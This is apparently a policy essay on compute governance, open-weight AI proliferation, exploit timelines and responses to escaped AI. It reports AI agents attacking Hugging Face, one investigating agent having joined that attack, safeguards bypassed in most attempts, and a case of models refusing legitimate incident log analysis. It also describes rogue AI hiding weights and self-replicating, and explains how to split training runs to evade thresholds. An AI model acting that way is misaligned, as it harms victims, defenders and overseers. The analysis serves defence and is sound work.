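A developer might avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a training run across many smaller sites, but exchanging data between sites can be slow. Suppose each site has its own copy of a 100-billion-parameter model, and the sites have to combine their changes. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange involves about 200 GB, which takes 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, they spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

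If each site instead trains alone for 500 steps before exchanging updates, it computes for 83 minutes and then waits 27 minutes. Waiting takes up about a quarter of the run, and the resulting model may be somewhat worse. A developer could then complete 10^26 operations in 90 days with about 48 sites of 900 H100s each, every one below the threshold.

This is a serious gap in any rule that applies to each building separately. A better rule would count all the chips an organisation owns or rents, wherever they are. Running forty-eight sites also involves many contracts, employees and steady data transfers that investigators could notice, unless the sites are in countries that don't investigate. Ansari reports that software that detects training becomes less accurate when a run is spread across providers, so investigators would have to rely more on records than on the software.

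Volunteers with gaming cards are less of a worry for now, because training takes several times as much memory as inference and home connections are slow. Volunteers could still fine-tune a published model, and no chip rule is likely to prevent that.

### Chinese chips and countries that stay out

American rules apply to chips made with American technology. China is building its own chips, which a registry run from Washington can't count. In January 2026 the United States allowed some sales of H200 chips, a generation older than Blackwell, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that the sales helped those companies train leading models without slowing China's push to replace American chips. The MATCH Act targets an earlier stage of production by withholding the machines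 that Chinese chip factories need. That might delay China's chipmaking by some years, but it would also give China more reason to build the machines itself.

The restrictions also make cooperation harder. In July, Beijing denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A government that can't buy foreign chips has little reason to let foreigners count the ones it makes. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that bitter rivals have cooperated on dangerous materials before, as when the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia was poor then and got money and help in return, so China would probably want something too, perhaps easier access to chips.

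Smaller countries are easier to influence while they depend on imported chips. In the November rule, the United States warns that it may impose import restrictions, new licence requirements or bans on particular companies if a government tolerates evasion. These measures would work better against a country that hosts large data centres than against one with a few thousand smuggled GPUs. The United States and China have about 90% of the world's GPU cluster performance, so an agreement between them would cover most large training runs. But 10,000 agents running Kimi K3 would need only about 6,400 H100s, and a single country that refused to take part could host them.

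### "Superintelligence Strategy" and an international halt

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that major powers will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that endangers them, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorists and small hostile states are harder to deter, so the nonproliferation chapter proposes keeping dangerous AI capabilities from them by controlling chips, protecting weights and building safeguards into AI services. Its central idea is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium.

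Comparing AI chips to uranium works fairly well for building a new model, which takes a large number of scarce chips that few suppliers can make. Hendrycks and colleagues support the comparison by citing a correlation above 95% between the computation used to train a model and its benchmark scores. But a group that downloads a finished model needs only enough chips to run it. The hardware needed for a given AI ability also keeps shrinking, whereas a bomb takes a certain amount of uranium however many people have the design. The chapter's chip controls therefore depend heavily on its other proposal, keeping dangerous weights secret, and an open release of those weights would undo much of the plan.

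Sabotage wouldn't solve this either. A state can damage one enormous data centre, but it can't usefully attack thousands of private servers running the same downloaded model. It might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a threatening one, and the country it attacks might treat the sabotage as an act of war.

Other proposals aim to stop the training of more powerful models everywhere. Ansari describes Ramiah and colleagues' "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries, licences and caps on the number of operations a chip may perform. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty whose members would verify one another's compliance. Barnett and colleagues consider how inspectors might confirm that chip factories had shut down, for example by monitoring their electricity use.

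If a halt held, it would do more for containment than any measure applied to one country, because nobody can publish or steal a model that was never trained. It would not recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and people could keep improving those models with fine-tuning and better tools. The limit on training would also have to fall as algorithms improved.

Inspectors would need to confirm that countries had declared all their large sites and that none of these sites was being used for forbidden training. They could find an undeclared site using satellite images or by detecting its heat. Checking what the chips in a declared site are doing is much harder. The most useful tools for this are on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a training run involved. Ansari rates these among the least mature of the 20 tools in the hardware study.

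Ansari therefore argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, instead of hardware that nobody can defeat. This is more realistic, but works only if inspectors find the signs before the cheating country finishes its training run. A run may take 90 days, so annual inspections would be too infrequent.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site's code and report only whether it broke the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They call this speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspector. The 2026 incidents give some reason for caution, because one of the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack had taken part in it.

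### Surveillance and concentrated power

Opponents worry that a system built to find dangerous AI projects could also find dissidents, competitors and foreign companies' secrets. Bernabei and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, warn that compute governance faces domestic privacy obstacles even where the technology works. Ansari adds that these obstacles are greater for inference, because checking each request exposes what a person asked, while checking a training run mostly exposes what a company is building.

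Rules can intrude less on privacy by collecting less data. A chip-hour total and a verified company name are enough to enforce a reporting threshold, so a provider wouldn't have to read anyone's prompts. The law could require investigators to get a court order for more information and providers to delete old records. These protections are much easier to maintain if the rules cover a few thousand large sites than if they cover every powerful computer.

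Privacy rules do less to limit concentrated power. Even if everyone can download the best models, a permit system for chips could leave only a few governments and companies able to run tens of thousands of copies. Permit holders would also have good reason to describe their rivals as unsafe. Nvidia can already decide which neoclouds grow, and according to Faisal, it can take back the chips if a data centre falls behind schedule.

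Chips are already concentrated without such rules, so the power officials would hold by law should be compared with the power companies already hold through wealth. Officials answer to courts and voters, at least in democracies, but they can also use force. Splitting the authority would help. One body could keep the registry, another could order a shutdown, and a court could review the order within days. An international halt would be the hardest case, because its enforcers would need power over every large data centre in the world, and no existing court could overrule them.

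## What protects people if capable models run outside anyone's control?

Once anyone can download a model with dangerous abilities, people's safety depends on how well they have protected whatever an attacker might target. Defences against hacking can work well if organisations install fixes within days. Defences against engineered diseases are much weaker, and nobody has a reliable way to stop a highly capable AI that has already spread around the world.

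### Using the months before release

Defenders have an adaptation window between the day a capability first appears in closed models and the day it becomes freely available. AISI calls this "preparation time". For Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks, it lasted about five months. During the window, people with access to the closed model have to find the flaws it could exploit, developers have to fix them, and users have to install the fixes. Users are protected in time only if

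time to find + time to fix + time to install < adaptation window

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for this purpose. Finding flaws was quicker than the rest of the work. Participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

The next stage can go well, as it did at Mozilla. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a statement by Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, quoted by Willison (2026). Holley concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

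Most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has reported to such projects. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, the record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

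KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that this record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. The objection is fair, since Mozilla fixed more flaws in one Firefox release than the whole record shows. But the record covers many of the projects least able to keep up, and their backlog is growing.

Part of the delay comes from checking the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings before sending them to maintainers, and cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). This saves volunteers a lot of time, but somebody has to pay for the checking.

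Disclosure customs also date from a time when things moved more slowly. Anthropic follows the industry convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix is available if that comes sooner. A 90-day wait takes up more than half of a five-month window.

### When a fix helps the attacker

Attackers can work out a software flaw from its published fix, so users are at risk until they install it. Security researchers call this period the patch gap. Working out the flaw used to take scarce experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

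Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. The first took less than an hour. Half of the fixes had taken 19 days or more to reach a Firefox release. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code for Windows, but the model still built exploits from eight of 21 Windows fixes, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11.

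These tests used a closed model with its safeguards off, and the Firefox tests covered only one component of the browser. In October, Epoch AI showed that an open-weight model could attack the whole browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only what was public when each Firefox version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

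The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time.

A new attacker would probably pay more than $1,000 at first. Epoch spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Chrome and never broke in. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Future attacks on Firefox should therefore be harder, though newer open models may be better at them.

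Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is still too slow. If a fix becomes public just after one release and goes out in the next, an attacker who needs two days to turn it into an attack has another five to use it. Some users then wait days before restarting their browsers. To stay ahead of an attack that takes 12 to 48 hours to develop, a developer would have to release a security fix within hours of publishing it.

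Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. That would help, but information about a flaw can still leak. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it involved. Attackers are already fast. According to Digital Today, Google recorded an attack on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after a flaw in it became public.

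Companies often have good reasons for installing fixes slowly. Staff need to test a fix in case it crashes something, and many fixes require downtime, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains. Medical devices and factory controls are even harder to update quickly, because many have fixed maintenance periods or depend on the manufacturer for updates. A hospital that can't update a scanner quickly can at least keep it off the internet.

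AI might eventually shorten the wait for patches. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how organisations could use agents to find and patch flaws in their own running software without waiting for the vendor. A hospital that patched a scanner this way would still have to check that the patch didn't break it.

By early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Interconnects. This is weak evidence of safety, because victims seldom learn which model an attacker used. Even with a working exploit, though, an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

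### How Hugging Face investigated its attackers

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after Claude models refused to analyse the logs of the July attack. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the provider's filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used the open model on its own machines to reconstruct the timeline, identify the affected passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent none of the attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

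Hugging Face advised choosing and testing a capable model that you can run yourself before an attack happens. It didn't conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the case more strongly to Fortune (2026): "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue isn't neutral, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the refusals did delay a real investigation.

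Closed developers could reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic has done with Glasswing. But a small charity or a town council is unlikely to have been approved when an attack begins, and it may not want to send stolen passwords to another company. An open model is a sensible backup, and renting enough hardware to run GLM-5.2 costs about $10 an hour.

The episode is weaker support for publishing the strongest models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyze the logs despite being months behind the best closed models at hacking. Defenders could keep using models like it even if developers delayed the first open release of a model with a dangerous new ability.

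### Can controlled models protect people from uncontrolled ones?

Optimists argue that the companies with the best closed models also have far more chips than any criminal. If these companies work with defenders, they can run better models in greater numbers, find flaws first and watch for intruders. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that a complete defence would be hard to build, but that if defenders could stop even a superintelligent AI at the moment it tried to do harm, open models would no longer threaten human survival, regardless of who ran them or what that person wanted.

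Hacking suits this argument best, because defenders can search a program for flaws before anyone uses it. But they have to be thorough. Take a program with 100 flaws, and suppose that an attacker's model has a 20% chance of finding each one. If defenders independently find and fix each flaw with probability 90%, the chance that the attacker finds at least one that they missed is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.20)^100 = 0.87

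If defenders raise their rate to 99%, the attacker's chance falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, and in practice both sides would tend to find the same easy flaws, which helps the defenders. The example still shows why a large computing advantage is useful, since it lets defenders keep searching long after the obvious flaws are gone.

Computation is also cheap compared with the damage from a serious attack. Testing how easily an attacker could exploit each of the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed in April would cost $423,000, at $1,000 per bug. Software companies could use such results to decide which fixes to release first.

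Ordinary precautions also help. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, so a model that completes an attack there might fail against a company that detects and stops it. Organisations that update quickly and keep backups can therefore probably withstand most hacking by today's open models. Hospitals, utilities and small businesses with old equipment will suffer more, and giving AI companies more chips won't replace that equipment.

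Fraud is similar. Banks can delay unusual payments, and companies can confirm a request by calling a number they already have. Some people will lose money, and these checks will slow everyone's transactions, but society can recover from both.

Biological threats are much harder to defend against. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was a record. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 16,000-fold in 14 weeks. Controlled models might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them. Better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would slow many airborne diseases whatever their origin, but upgrading the ventilation in enough buildings would take years.

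Protecting people from pandemic pathogens therefore still requires preventing access to both capable models and the materials needed to make the pathogens. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check orders for dangerous sequences. These checks would remain useful after a model leaked, because someone with a design would still need the DNA.

### Responding to an escaped AI

Stopping an AI that is already acting outside anyone's control starts with detecting it. Hugging Face noticed its intruder when an AI system that sorts security alerts linked several of them. The company still didn't know which model was involved, and OpenAI took eight days to discover that its own agents were responsible. Such uncertainty would matter even more in an international crisis. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents.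 RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because the answer would shape how other countries responded.

Once responders have found the AI, they need to isolate the machines it uses, shut it down and rebuild what it damaged. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for the extreme cases, where regaining control would be very costly. The framework leaves out detection, which is a serious gap, but it is useful on what to do once the AI has been found.

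Gruetzemacher separates accidents from cases where an AI resists control. In an accident, agents might interact too quickly for people to keep up. The remedy is an automatic circuit breaker, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. People can reset it once they understand the problem. An AI that resists control may adapt to each measure, so responders escalate step by step and keep every restriction in place until they have checked that the danger is over.

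| Severity | Accident | AI resisting control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one data centre affected | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, divided national networks | Network shutdowns, loss of access to computing power |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Power and industrial production switched off |

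A response should be used only if the damage it would cause roughly matches the damage from the incident. For example, cutting off a cloud region might stop an AI but also disable hospitals that rely on the same servers. The Hugging Face attack would fall into Class 0 because OpenAI could end it by stopping its own agents.

Responders have the best chance of stopping an escaped model early, while it still depends on a few machines that they can identify. That period could be short, because at the success rate in Palisade's tests, a small model could produce another copy within about three hours. Hosting companies would therefore need to know in advance whom to call and who may order a shutdown. Owners of hijacked machines face the same problem, and the post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack described in SANS's *SEC536* recommends that somebody be given the authority, before any incident,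 to shut agents down.

Gruetzemacher warns that switching systems back on can restart the AI if any copies remain. For instance, an AI might hide parts of its weights on many household devices and reassemble itself once the restrictions ended. Responders therefore have to remove any remaining copies as well as interrupt the AI.

If a closed model is stolen or escapes, finding every outside copy would restore containment. Anyone can download an open-weight model again, so fixing the flaws that its copies exploited matters more than finding every copy.

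Hugging Face recovered from the attack with fairly ordinary measures. It closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced passwords and keys. It also changed its alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day, because the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. The post-mortem recommends rebuilding from copies known to be clean, since an AI's reconstruction of an attack may include invented steps. Log analysis like Hugging Face's is a quick guide to the damage, but staff shouldn't rely on it to decide which machines are safe.

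### The last resorts

None of this would be enough against a highly capable AI that had already spread across the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three drastic responses that one country might in principle carry out quickly and finds none of them reliable. All three are hard to carry out and could cause catastrophic damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

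One option for stopping an AI that is running outside anyone's control is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area. The pulse would also damage power grids, hospital equipment and the computers people would need for the recovery. Machines outside the affected area would keep working, so stopping an AI everywhere would take several explosions.

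Another option is to shut down the global internet. It has no single off switch, and Vermeer considers a complete shutdown particularly difficult. A partial shutdown could disrupt an AI's coordination without stopping copies that run on local machines. Shops, hospitals and payment systems would also lose their connections. Gruetzemacher expects supply chains to suffer severely after only days of disruption.

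The remaining option is to release other AI systems, either to hunt the rogue AI or to multiply so fast that they use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer is unsure whether the multiplying kind could compete. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter would probably need to be as free of restrictions as its target, so the people who released it might end up with two AIs they couldn't control. Both kinds are still hypothetical. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for removing hidden copies after a shutdown than for stopping the AI in the first place.

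Preparation could make a shutdown less deadly. Gruetzemacher recommends reserves of food and medicine, backup power, and physical switches at power plants that no software can override. These would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are worth having even if no AI escapes. But building them nationwide would take a long time, and Gruetzemacher can't say which organisation could manage some of the work.

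No open-weight model today is known to be able to survive a determined worldwide effort to remove it. If a developer built and published one that could, defending against it would be as hard as defending against a published model that could design a pandemic. Defenders could use the adaptation window to improve software and stockpile supplies, but once it closed they would have no dependable way to end the threat.
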